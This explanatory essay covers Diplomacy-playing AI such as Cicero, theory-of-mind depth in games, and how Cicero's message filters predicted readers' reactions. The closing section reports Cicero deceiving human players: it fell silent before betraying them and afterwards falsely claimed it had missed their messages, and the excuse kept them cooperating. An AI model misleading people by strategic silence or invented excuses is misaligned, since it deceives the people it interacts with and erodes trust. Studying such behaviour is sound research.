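# Diplomacy-playing AI and domains where other agents react to the solver

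## What makes Diplomacy different from a problem the solver can stand outside?

Diplomacy is a board game, designed by Allan B. Calhamer in the 1950s, in which seven players each command a great power of Europe in the years before the First World War. It has no dice, so a player's success depends almost entirely on what the other six do, and the players spend much of their time proposing alliances, trading promises and working out whom to believe. AI researchers have used the game as a test for decades. The best-known result is Cicero, a program built at Meta. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* as the first program to play the game, negotiation included, about as well as people do.

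A Diplomacy player deals with people who form expectations about that player and act on them, whereas a chess engine or a theorem prover can leave itself out of the problem it works on. This raises the general question of how much a system must represent about itself to do well among people who react to it, and whether that includes knowing what it is.

### The rules that matter

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 land and sea provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each power starts with three centres, except Russia, which has four, and the remaining twelve start unowned. A power can maintain one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls, so taking a neighbour's centre usually gives the attacker one more unit and leaves the neighbour with one fewer.

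A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. Often nobody does. In the human games that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, collected, about 40% had an outright winner and the rest ended in draws. Tournaments therefore need a way to score unfinished games. In the one used for Cicero, each player's share of the points is proportional to the square of the number of centres that player holds:

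score of player *i* = *C*ᵢ² / (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²)

If three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the average is always one seventh, or a little over 14%.

Each game year has two main turns, spring and fall, and each turn begins with talk. Under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players may say anything, in private or in public, and nothing they say or sign binds them. Every player then secretly writes one order for each unit. The players reveal all the orders at once and work out the results together, so nobody can see whether an ally has kept a promise before deciding whether to keep their own.

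Full-press Diplomacy includes private negotiation. In no-press Diplomacy, players send no messages but can still communicate through their orders. Paquette and colleagues describe how a player can offer an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit without being asked, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter.

### Why a player can rarely advance alone

Because all units have the same strength and a province can hold only one unit, the support order is central to the game.

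France has an army in Marseilles and wants to take Burgundy, which a German army occupies. If the French army attacks alone, the two armies are equally strong and neither moves. But France has a second army in Gascony, which also borders Burgundy, and that army can give up its own move to support the attack. The player writes "A Gas S A Mar–Bur", meaning that the army in Gascony supports the army in Marseilles in its move to Burgundy. The attack now has a strength of two against one, so the German army has to retreat and the army from Marseilles moves in.

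Germany could respond by using an army in Munich to support the army in Burgundy. That makes it two against two, and again nothing moves. France could add the army in Paris and attack with three. Germany could also look for an ally. If Italy had an army in Spain, that army could attack Gascony, which would cancel the French support even if the attack failed.

France begins the game with three units, and its nearest neighbours, England, Germany and Italy, have nine between them. If France attacks with every unit, it leaves the rest of the country undefended, and a defender with one ally can usually match the attack. Bakhtin and colleagues, describing the rules, also conclude that players often cannot make real progress alone and so have to negotiate.

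Players negotiate mostly over support, because a unit may support another player's unit. In one example from the Cicero paper, an English fleet in the North Sea supports a French army moving from Belgium into Holland. The support counts only if it matches the move France orders, so the two players have to settle the details beforehand. Suppose they do, and Germany holds Holland with one army. France takes Holland if England keeps its word, but the attack fails if England writes some other order. England could also keep its word and still betray France by moving a second fleet from the English Channel into Belgium on the same turn, since the French army is leaving it.

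France therefore has to predict England's orders before writing its own. England's orders depend on what England expects France to do this turn and later, including whether France will return the favour.

### Chess positions and theorems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes between acting on a passive world and acting on one that tries to anticipate the action. To kick a rock down a hill, a person needs to know the rock's weight and the slope of the ground, neither of which depends on the kicker's plans. If the target is another person, the kicker should hide the intention and expect to be kicked back.

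Proving a theorem is a problem the solver can stand outside, because whether a statement follows from the axioms does not depend on what anyone thinks of the mathematician or program trying to prove it.

A chess opponent does try to anticipate what a player will do, but the player doesn't need to take this into account. Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A policy gives the probability of each action a player might take in a given situation. In Diplomacy, for example, a French policy for one turn might be to attack Burgundy 70% of the time and hold 30% of the time. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that two-player zero-sum games have policies that do not lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. A chess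 engine with such a policy might win faster by exploiting a particular opponent's beliefs about it, but it doesn't need to, because the best result it can force from a position does not depend on those beliefs.

Programs can approach policies of this kind through self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself. Self-play produced superhuman chess and Go programs. In games that call for cooperation, self-play is no longer guaranteed to approach such policies, and Bakhtin and colleagues stress that unlimited computing power would not change this. There may be endlessly many workable conventions for how allies should treat one another, and people use only a few of them, so copies of a program can settle on conventions that no human shares. For example, programs that invented a language among themselves would almost certainly not invent English.

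A Diplomacy board shows only part of the problem, because a player's prospects also depend on what the other players believe. With the units in the same positions, France may be well placed if England trusts it and close to collapse if England has just caught it lying.

### Seat, reputation and nature

"Knowing about itself" can mean several things for a player in France's position, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

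The most basic difference is that a Diplomacy player needs **knowledge of the seat**, which means knowing which player in the game its actions belong to. Philosophers call such beliefs self-locating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells David Lewis's story of two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Similarly, a Diplomacy player could know the full position of all seven powers without knowing which one to write orders for.

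DipNet, the neural network that Paquette and colleagues trained on human games, takes as input the state of the board, the previous orders, and a label for the power whose orders it should produce. The same network can play any of the seven powers, and changing the label from France to Turkey changes which side it plays. At this level, that simple label is all the self-knowledge a program needs, and it would be odd to call it self-awareness.

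A player may also have a **model of how it is seen**, a representation of what others expect it to do or take it to be. If France believes that England will support the attack on Holland, that is a first-order belief, which concerns what another player will do or thinks. If France believes that England expects a French fleet to enter the Channel, that is a second-order belief, which concerns what England believes about France. With the second-order belief, France can see that England will probably keep a fleet at home, and that a promise to stay out of the Channel might free that fleet for Holland. France can also consider whether England would believe the promise. Bakhtin and colleagues list among the game's difficulties that an agent has to allow for other players lying and for their doubts about its own honesty.

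A program's model of how other players see it can be very simple. Diplodocus, the no-press program that Bakhtin and colleagues built shortly before Cicero, plans as though all the players share a rough estimate of how closely each of them sticks to ordinary human play. It then chooses its own move by sticking less closely to human play, because the others do not know what type of player it really is. A setting in the planner controls the difference between what they expect and what Diplodocus does.

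Finally, **knowledge of its own nature** means knowing that one is a computer program, trained and run by someone. Researchers usually discuss this as part of situational awareness, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as a system's ability to understand what it is, recognise its circumstances and adapt to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a test in which the experimenter tells a model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels. The lowest, recognising oneself as an AI, and the third, understanding one's own training, are close to what "nature" means here. The other levels are telling a test from real use, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's future, and predicting one's own behaviour.

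A program playing France could have all of this knowledge and get no help from it in choosing between Burgundy and the Channel, since the legal orders and their effects are the same for programs and people. The knowledge might help indirectly if France models itself as a program, because it could then infer that its messages contain slips no human would make and that England may have noticed. But England's suspicion is about how it sees France. That suspicion affects the game whether or not it is correct, and England could also suspect a human playing France.

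### The claim and the program

The claim here is that playing competently among agents who model you requires a model of how they see you. Few would dispute that a player must know which seat it holds, because it can't write orders otherwise. The Holland attack supports the further claim, since England's support depends on what England expects of France, and France will choose badly if it ignores those expectations. But France could learn from thousands of games which moves and messages tend to bring support and which tend to bring attack, without representing anyone's opinions. The claim then depends largely on whether such habits are good enough against people, and whether they already amount to a model of how others see France.

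The answer matters to people who hope to build capable systems that know nothing of themselves. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a question-answering system whose picture of the world contains no concept of "me", on the theory that it would be safe and still competitive with other AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead try to make AI safe by giving it no goals, and they accept that a good predictor has to understand the consequences of its own predictions when those predictions influence the world.

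Cicero is a good test case because its designers had to decide explicitly what it would represent. The early Diplomacy programs ran on hand-written rules and negotiated, if at all, in fixed codes. DipNet introduced neural networks that imitate human players, but only for no-press games. DORA, in 2021, learned by self-play with no human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game it played poorly with anyone but copies of itself. Diplodocus combined self-play with a model of human habits, and its two versions had the best average scores among regular entrants in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people. Cicero added conversation. It predicts the other players' moves from the board and their messages to it, plans its own moves, and generates messages to fit the plan. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league whose players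 did not know one of them was a program.

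## Why does the best move depend on what others expect of you?

When France asked England to support its attack on Holland, England's answer depended on what it expected France to do. Two small games show how such expectations affect the choice of a move. In one, France attacks an enemy and does best if the enemy expects a different move. In the other, France needs an ally's help and gets it only if the ally expects France to keep its word. The payoffs are illustrative, but both situations come up in ordinary play.

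### Attacking where the enemy does not expect it

France has a fleet in the North Sea, which borders both Belgium and Holland. Germany owns both provinces but has only one army nearby, in the Ruhr, so it can guard only one of them. France's attack succeeds only if Germany is guarding the other province. Belgium is worth 2 and Holland 1, and whatever France gains, Germany loses.

| France's gain | Germany guards Belgium | Germany guards Holland |
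|---|---|---|
| France attacks Belgium | 0 | 2 |
| France attacks Holland | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Germany thinks that France will attack Belgium with probability *q*. If Germany guards Belgium, it loses Holland whenever France goes there, so its expected loss is 1 − *q*. If it guards Holland, its expected loss is 2*q*. Guarding Belgium is the better choice when

1 − *q* < 2*q*, that is, when *q* > 1/3.

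France's best target therefore depends on what Germany expects France to do. If Germany thinks there is a 40% chance that France will attack Belgium, it guards Belgium, and France should take Holland. At 30%, Germany guards Holland and France should take Belgium, even though the units are in the same places. To choose well, France seems to need a second-order belief, an estimate of what Germany believes about France.

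But France can avoid the question by choosing at random. Let *p* be the probability that France attacks Belgium. France gains 1 − *p* on average if Germany guards Belgium and 2*p* if Germany guards Holland. The two are equal when *p* = 1/3, and France then expects to gain 2/3 whatever Germany does. With any other *p*, France expects less than 2/3 against one of Germany's two choices. So France can roll a die, attack Belgium on a one or a two, and attack Holland otherwise.

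Germany can protect itself in the same way by guarding Belgium two-thirds of the time, which leaves France with 2/3 from either target. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium. Germany guards the more valuable province more often, which helps explain why France attacks it less often.

France can find this policy from the table of payoffs alone, without estimating Germany's beliefs. Even if Germany learned the policy in advance, it would do no better as long as it couldn't see the die. For a similar reason, a chess engine doesn't need to consider what its opponent thinks of it.

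The drawback of rolling the die is that France no longer profits from Germany's mistakes. If Germany guards Belgium every time, France could gain 1 per turn by always attacking Holland, instead of the 2/3 it gets from the die. But France would have to predict what Germany will do, and attacking Holland beats rolling the die only if Germany guards Belgium more than two-thirds of the time.

### Asking an ally for support

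Now France wants English support for an attack, and promises something in return. England gains 1 by giving support if France keeps its word, loses 2 if France breaks it, and gains nothing by staying out. If England trusts France with probability *t*, supporting France is worth

*t* × 1 − (1 − *t*) × 2 = 3*t* − 2,

which is positive only when *t* is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 England is indifferent. Without English support the attack fails and France gains nothing.

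France can't guarantee itself more than zero, even by randomizing its orders, because England can stay out whatever France does. England will support France if it thinks France is 70% likely to keep its promise, but not if it thinks the chance is 50%, regardless of what France actually intends. France's actual reliability matters only through its effect on what England believes.

Breaking a promise can lose a player more in future support than it gains now. Suppose England judges France by its record, and France has kept seven of its ten promises, or 70%, which is just enough for England to support it. If France breaks the next promise, its record falls to seven out of eleven, or 64%, and the support stops. If the supported attack is worth 2 to France when it keeps its word and 3 when it doesn't, breaking the promise gains France 1 this turn but loses it 2 the next time England would have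 helped. A French player who looks only at the current turn will miss that loss.

France wants to be hard to predict against Germany but predictable, at least in one respect, with England. A Diplomacy player usually has to manage both at once, often with the same orders, because all the players see how France treated England.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

If France tries to outguess Germany, its reasoning goes in a circle. Germany expects France to prefer Belgium, which is worth more, and so guards Belgium. France foresees this and attacks Holland. Germany foresees that and guards Holland, so France should attack Belgium after all. The same steps then repeat, and the game gives France no reason to stop at one step rather than another.

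Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" and thought it was the main reason game theory had made so little progress with players who lack information about one another. The number of expectations grows quickly with the number of players. With *n* players, each must form *n* − 1 expectations about what the others want and (*n* − 1)² about what the others expect. Diplomacy has seven players, so each must form 6 first-order expectations, 36 second-order and 216 third-order.

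Harsanyi solved this by replacing the whole series with a single lottery. Before play begins, the lottery assigns each player a type, which determines what that player wants and how much they know about the others. Each player sees only their own type, but everyone knows the lottery's odds.

In the support game, there might be two types of French player, a loyal one who always keeps promises and an opportunist who always breaks them. A random draw makes France loyal 70% of the time. England can't see which type it faces, so it trusts France at 70% and gives its support. Both players know the odds of the draw, so France knows how much England trusts it, England knows that France knows, and so on without end. The opportunist gets the support too, because England thinks France is probably loyal. Planning in Diplodocus, the no-press program described earlier, similarly assumes that the other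 players know only a range of types the program might belong to.

The weak point of Harsanyi's method is the lottery, because most of his analysis assumes that all the players derive their beliefs from the same odds, although he also extends the theory to cases where they do not. Seven strangers at a Diplomacy board have no agreed figure for how many French players are loyal. The method also doesn't make anyone's reasoning simpler. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, points out that the standard framework treats players as if they reasoned to infinite depth, and generalises Harsanyi's types to relax this assumption.

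A program that has to compute its moves needs a simpler model of other agents. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) builds such models in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 agent it might be facing, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on up to a chosen level. The program predicts what others will do by solving the lowest level first and working upwards, so the calculation always ends.

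In one example game, two agents face the same two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. An agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. On each turn, it can open a door or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door and earlier growls no longer help locate it, so each agent needs to predict whether the other will open one. An agent that treats the other as noise assumes that it opens each door with a probability of 10% on every turn. A level-1 agent keeps track of what the other has probably heard. In one case, with two turns left, it calculates that the other will listen with a probability of about 97%, so it can rely more on what it has heard itself.

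With one turn left, the level-1 agent has no advantage. With two, it does better because it accounts for the other agent changing its plan as the end approaches. With three, it also benefits from tracking the other agent's beliefs. The example supports modelling what others believe about the tiger, but not what they believe about the agent itself, because the level-1 agent doesn't model that.

Reasoning at deeper levels takes much more computation. If the program considers *M* possible models at each level, planning at level *l* means solving on the order of *M*^*l* problems, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. The agent can still fail against someone who reasons more deeply. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add that no finite level would remove this weakness, because a perfectly rational agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself. They compare the resulting impossibility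 to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent system of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

It may be enough to know how many steps of "I think that you think" real opponents use. Economists have estimated this by finding the number of steps that best explains people's choices. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) cites an estimate by Camerer, Ho and Chong that people playing a game once use about 1.5 steps on average. Reasoning further than the opponent expects can then do harm. If Germany simply guards Belgium, the more valuable province, France should attack Holland, and a French player who reasons two steps further will attack Belgium and fail. Cicero also relied on evidence about people, using a prediction learned from human games.

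*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep the full regress, in which agents predict one another's predictions without end. It describes agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. Such an agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else. If the true universe is among those it considers, its predictions approach the truth, and several such agents can predict one another consistently without cutting off the regress. An agent may also use itself as evidence about others, since if it predicts that it will cooperate, it can expect a copy of itself to do the same.

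This requires the agent to represent much more about itself than the label "France". It must represent its own behaviour, but it need not know that it is a program. The strongest results concern idealised agents that start by treating every computable universe as possible, which no real machine could do. These results show that the regress has a consistent solution, but a Diplomacy program would still have to cut the regress off at some depth.

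### How many steps are worth taking?

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) tested this by having simulated agents play one another. The agents differed in how many times they could switch to the opponent's point of view, called their depth here. Suppose both players in a game of rock-paper-scissors have mostly played paper so far.

| Depth | The agent's reasoning | Its move |
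|---|---|---|
| 0 | She usually plays paper | Scissors |
| 1 | She expects paper from me, so she will play scissors | Rock |
| 2 | She thinks I expect paper from her and will play scissors, so she will play rock | Paper |
| 3 | She reasons like a depth-2 agent, so she will play paper | Scissors |

The depth-0 agent has only a first-order belief, while the depth-1 agent has a second-order one. (De Weerd and colleagues call a second-order belief first-order theory of mind, so their numbers are one lower.) An agent of any depth also makes every shallower prediction and comes to rely on whichever prediction has been right lately. It gains confidence in a deeper prediction only when the shallower ones have failed.

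Each agent played an opponent whose depth was one lower. The researchers tested every combination of learning speeds, which ranged from never changing beliefs to considering only the last move, and averaged 500 matches of 20 games for each combination. In rock-paper-scissors, the depth-1 agent beat the depth-0 agent at all but the lowest learning speeds, and won almost every game when both learned fast. The depth-2 agent beat the depth-1 agent nearly as clearly, but the depth-3 agent had only a small advantage over the depth-2 agent. The depth-4 agent had no advantage over the depth-3 agent, and the faster learner usually won.

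This may simply be because there are only three moves, so the depth-3 agent in the table is back at scissors, where the depth-0 agent began. De Weerd and colleagues therefore tried a version with five moves, each beaten by exactly one other, and found the same decline. They also found it in a bidding game where each player has five tokens, numbered one to five, and plays one per round, and the higher token wins. On a scale from −1 to 1, the depth-2 agent's advantage in that game was on average 0.13 smaller than the depth-1 agent's. The depth-3 agent's advantage exceeded 0.1 only against an opponent that did not learn.

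Their explanation is that a depth-3 agent has a better model than its depth-2 opponent, but the opponent keeps changing its strategy. The depth-2 agent's predictions all begin to fail, so it loses confidence in them and falls back on depth 0, then recovers when the depth-3 agent adjusts. Depth also helped less in a variant where every move has two equally good replies, which makes opponents harder to predict.

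Any player can secure an average of zero in each of these games by choosing at random, just as France can secure 2/3 by rolling a die. But a random player gains nothing from a weak opponent. De Weerd and colleagues mention a rock-paper-scissors tournament for computer programs in 2000, where random play earned only an average score. The winning program looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for them doing the same to it.

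The simulated players were easier to predict than people are. They always chose the move they thought best, and they all worked the same way, so an agent could usually come close to predicting its opponent by imagining itself in the opponent's place. The games were also purely competitive, so they resemble the attack on Belgium more than the request for support.

### Negotiating with an agent that has a hidden goal

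De Weerd and colleagues' *Negotiating with other minds* uses Colored Trails, a game with room for cooperation. Two players start at the centre of a board of 25 coloured tiles, each with four coloured chips and a secret goal at least three steps away. To step onto a tile, a player must hand in a chip of its colour. Players earn 100 points for each step towards the goal, 500 more for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. Before moving, they take turns proposing trades until one accepts or walks away, and both lose a point each round. They can't talk, so their offers are the only clue to what they want.

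A depth-0 agent learns which kinds of offer its partner tends to accept. A depth-1 agent works out the partner's likely goal from the partner's offers. A depth-2 agent also considers what its own offers reveal, and can use them to make its goal clear or to mislead. The results are averages over 10 runs of 1,000 games, after a training period of 200 games, with a new board every time.

At the best learning speeds, two depth-0 agents together gained over 400 points in fewer than five turns. But each could get a larger share by conceding more slowly, and if neither conceded at all, they repeated the same offers until the negotiation failed. Replacing one of them with a depth-1 agent, which considers how its partner sees things, prevented this failure. The depth-1 agent made the concessions, so it did better than it would have with no deal but got a smaller share than its depth-0 partner.

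Depth 2 made the larger difference. A depth-2 agent usually got more than a depth-1 partner, whichever of them made the first offer. Two depth-2 agents divided the gains about equally, and the learning speed that was best for each was also best for the pair. Their joint total was still lower than the highest that two depth-0 agents could reach, partly because they opened with offers meant to draw out a better counteroffer, which took time. In an earlier, single-offer version of the game, the researchers had found no further benefit beyond depth 2.

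They then had 27 students play 24 games each, eight against an agent of each depth, without telling them that the agents differed. The students scored about 60 points more than the depth-0 agent and 50 fewer than the depth-1 agent, and did about as well as the depth-2 agent. Their offers also looked more like a depth-2 agent's when they were playing against one. This suggests that people reason more deeply when the situation requires it, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers compared offers and could not observe the reasoning behind them. The games with the depth-2 agent also came closest to using up all the available gains.

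Together with the results from the competitive games, this suggests that a player benefits from considering how others see it, and often from reasoning one step further, but rarely beyond that. These games all had two players and no conversation, so the number of useful steps could differ in Diplomacy.

### Does France have to work out what others expect?

In both examples, other players' expectations affect what France gains, but France doesn't necessarily have to calculate those expectations. Germany's opinion affects France only through the order Germany writes, and England's trust only through the support England gives. If France can predict the order or the support from what it can observe, such as the board and its own record of promises, it doesn't need to calculate what Germany or England thinks.

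The depth-0 negotiators did roughly this. If a partner had accepted 220 of 250 offers that gave two chips for one, the agent estimated an 88% chance that the partner would accept the next such offer. It did not model its partner as having a goal, let alone a view of the agent. De Weerd and colleagues also found that in rock-paper-scissors an agent seemed to gain more from a better memory of past moves than from reasoning about the opponent's mind. In the more complex bidding game, reasoning about the opponent gave benefits that memory did not.

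Explicit reasoning has an advantage in unfamiliar situations. Colored Trails has 5²⁴ possible boards, about 60 quadrillion, so an agent practically never sees the same one twice. To learn from experience, the depth-0 agent had to sort offers into 25 classes by how many chips each side gave up, and ignore the chips' colours when applying what it had learned to later games. An agent that thinks about its partner's goal can judge an offer even when both the offer and the board are new to it.

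Diplomacy positions and messages are similarly varied, so 25 classes would not help France much. A large neural network can learn much finer distinctions from past games, but we could not tell from good play alone whether it had learned to represent England's opinion of France or was predicting the support some other way.

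## How did Cicero judge how its messages would be read?

Each turn, Cicero's planner chose a move for Cicero and predicted everyone else's moves. To get help with that move, Cicero then had to message people who would infer from its words what it was about to do.

Suppose Cicero is playing France and plans to attack Burgundy. England has an army in neighboring Belgium that could support the attack. The planner passes the planned moves to a language model, which writes several candidate messages. Filters reject some of them, and Cicero sends one of the rest. Meta's announcement of the program, *CICERO* (2022), gives an example of a message it might send: "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

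### A language model that writes to a plan

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which was small even at the time, since GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. It learned first from internet text and then from nearly 13 million messages people had sent in 40,408 online games of Diplomacy. It learned to predict a player's next message from the conversation so far, the board, the recent orders and that player's rating. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and during play Cicero always set its own to 5 so that the model would imitate the best fifth of players.

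A model trained in this way writes what a person might write, which may not help France. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore gave it one more input, the intent, which consists of the planned moves for the sender and the recipient. The planner selects what is worth proposing, and the language model mostly has to word it. In one position they describe, England plans to land an army in Belgium, and the model generates a request for France to support the landing. When they change the plan so that England helps France into Belgium, the model generates an offer of support instead.

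To learn this, the model needed human messages labelled with intents, but the records of human games contain only messages and orders. Bakhtin and colleagues defined a message's intent as the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make, this turn and over the next few, if neither wrote anything more. The orders that players actually gave are a poor guide to intent, because the sender may have been lying or a later message may have changed the plan. If England promised to support France and then attacked it, a label based on England's orders would teach the model that a promise of support signals an attack.

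The researchers instead trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations and used its predictions as the labels. For each message, they gave this model the conversation only up to that point, followed by two invented messages in which the players told each other they had entered the orders they had discussed. The model therefore predicted what the players would do if they had just reached an agreement.

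The researchers also wanted to keep lies out of this model's training data, but nobody had marked which messages were lies. They looked for lies through the likely reaction of the victim. Using an early version of the dialogue model, they calculated how likely each player was to open the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". The lie score of a turn was the highest such probability for any pair of players:

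lie score = max over *i*, *j* of Σₘ *P*(player *i* sends accusation *m* to player *j* next turn)

Cicero's developers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset. The score depends on whether someone would feel lied to, so an unnoticed lie would probably stay in the data, and an honest misunderstanding might be removed.

On 194 messages that the researchers labelled by hand, the basic version of the labelling model predicted the right orders 77% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87% when the researchers started from a model that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages, to 93% when they added the invented agreements, and to 97% when they used the truthful subset.

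### Which move to ask for

Cicero's own half of the intent was the move it actually planned to make. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this to make Cicero as honest and as good at coordinating as possible, accepting the risk that it might tell an enemy where it was about to attack.

For England's half, Cicero considered only moves that England might realistically make. A move had to be at least a tenth as likely as England's most likely move, according to both the planner and a second model that had learned what people tend to discuss in such positions. Of these moves, Cicero chose the one with the highest expected value for itself.

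Suppose both models give a 50% chance that the English army stays where it is, 20% that it supports the attack on Burgundy, and 2% that it leaves Belgium so France can take it. The cut-off is then 5%. Cicero would gain most if England left Belgium, but the chance of that is below the cut-off, so Cicero asks for support instead. The planner also gives more weight to moves that are good for England, so Cicero tends to propose moves that England has some reason to accept.

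Two expert players, both members of the team, rated messages written for 126 positions. With intents, 93% of the messages were consistent with Cicero's plan and 87% with the state of the game, compared with 83% and 84% without intents. USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a reprinted news article, puts the remaining errors at about 10% of messages and quotes Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist who studies negotiating programs, as saying this suggests Cicero is "saying a lot of crap". But the experts rated the messages before any filtering, so the messages Cicero sent to people should have been better.

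### Two filters that consider the reader

Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, and one absurd message could lose it an ally. A group of 16 classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, filtered out nonsense. In the games against people, they rejected about half of the language model's messages. Two other filters were meant to predict how a message would affect its reader.

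The correspondence filter checks whether a message makes Cicero's planned move look less likely. A model that predicts orders from conversations estimates the probability of the move with and without the candidate message. If the message lowers the probability by more than 0.005, Cicero discards it. For example, if Cicero is playing France and plans to attack Burgundy, the model might estimate a 40% chance of that attack. A message promising to leave Burgundy alone might lower this to 10%, so Cicero would discard it. Bakhtin and colleagues say the filter is meant to strengthen the partner's impression that Cicero will do what it plans.

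The filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted Cicero's plan, and also rejected 24% of the others. The test set had 1,013 messages but only 20 contradictions, so the 65% represents 13 messages. The filter also didn't check for some contradictions. In one test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later wrote that it was "not a fan" of the move. The person playing Italy replied that Austria had suggested it.

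The value filter estimates how much a message would help or hurt Cicero. It adds the message to the conversation and recomputes the recipient's policy as if the recipient had read the message. For this it uses piKL, Cicero's planning method, which assumes that players pursue their own interests while staying close to how people usually play. The filter then calculates the expected value of Cicero's planned move against the new policy.

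The earlier example of Belgium and Holland shows how the two filters work together. France can attack either province, and Germany can guard only one. France has decided to attack Holland, which is worth 1 if Germany is guarding Belgium and 0 otherwise. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| France's message to Germany | Chance that Germany then guards Belgium | Value of attacking Holland |
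|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 60% | 0.6 |
| "I'm going to Holland" | 10% | 0.1 |
| "I'm going to Belgium" | 90% | 0.9 |

The value filter penalizes the honest message because it reveals the attack. The lie has the highest value, but the correspondence filter rejects it because it makes the attack on Holland look less likely. France can therefore send only small talk or no message at all.

In this calculation, Germany responds to France's messages without knowing France's plan. Bakhtin and colleagues designed it this way because real opponents don't know Cicero's plan either. If the simulated Germany knew the plan, it would guard Holland whatever France wrote, and every message would have a value of zero.

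The value filter also uses a second-order belief. To recompute Germany's policy, piKL starts from a prediction of what both players will do given the messages they have exchanged, and Germany's policy is partly a response to the policy predicted for France. Meta wrote in its announcement that Cicero also predicts what the other players think its policy will be. In this limited sense, Cicero modeled how other players saw it, using only probabilities of moves.

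Bakhtin and colleagues used the value filter cautiously. Cicero generated eight messages and applied the filter only if the expected scores of the best and worst differed by at least 0.007 (the average score is 0.143) or by a factor of at least 1.1. In these cases, about 15% of the total, Cicero discarded the three lowest-scoring messages and picked one of the other five at random. In a test on 127 situations, experts who had a preference between an accepted message and a rejected one chose the accepted one 62% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the filter helped slightly.

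### Why messages could work only through beliefs

Training a network on human games to predict the sender's final score directly from the message would be simpler, but the network could easily treat an effect of doing well as a cause. People write warmly to allies they are already doing well with, so the network might learn that warm messages win games.

Bakhtin and colleagues designed Cicero's value filter so that a message can change Cicero's expected score only by changing the prediction of what the players will do. In their words, "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". The prediction also assumes that readers look after their own interests. If France promises England something too good to be true, or asks it for an obviously bad move, piKL predicts that England will probably not go along, and the message gains France little. The researchers say this only partly solves the problem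 of cause and effect, because the initial prediction of how people react to a message still comes from patterns in human games.

Their simulated games show how badly a program can do if it relies on such patterns alone. One copy of Cicero played against six programs that only imitated human players, and its average score was 32%. When it sent about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50%, and what the messages said seemed to make no difference. The imitators had learned that people who receive many friendly messages tend to be friendly in return, which made them easy to exploit. Against six copies of Cicero, which also considered their own interests, sending more messages raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%.

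### Silence and excuses

The filters checked the messages Cicero sent, but a player can also mislead others by saying nothing. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, describes how it came to do this. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' reports of surprising behaviour by AI systems.

When Cicero planned to betray a player or do something else the player would dislike, it often stopped writing to that player. According to Zijlstra, the language model produced candidate messages that were honest about the plan, and the filter for strategic value then rejected them all. The same sometimes happened when an ally turned down Cicero's proposal and suggested a plan that was worse for Cicero, so the ally got no answer.

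The value filter probably wasn't the only cause, because the version that Bakhtin and colleagues describe discards only three messages out of eight. The other filters would have had to reject the remaining five. A separate model also determined whether Cicero should write to a player, without Cicero's plan as an input. On its own, this model produced too few messages, because it imitated average players, and the top 5% send almost 2.5 times as many. The researchers therefore made Cicero try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years, and later to anyone with whom it planned to cooperate. After the second year, Cicero was not prompted to write to players it planned only to attack.

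After a silence, Cicero often began the next turn by apologizing that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time and saying it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it picked this up from human players, who often do the same. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same person. The other player often forgave the move as a mistake and kept cooperating, which left Cicero better off than if it had told the truth beforehand.

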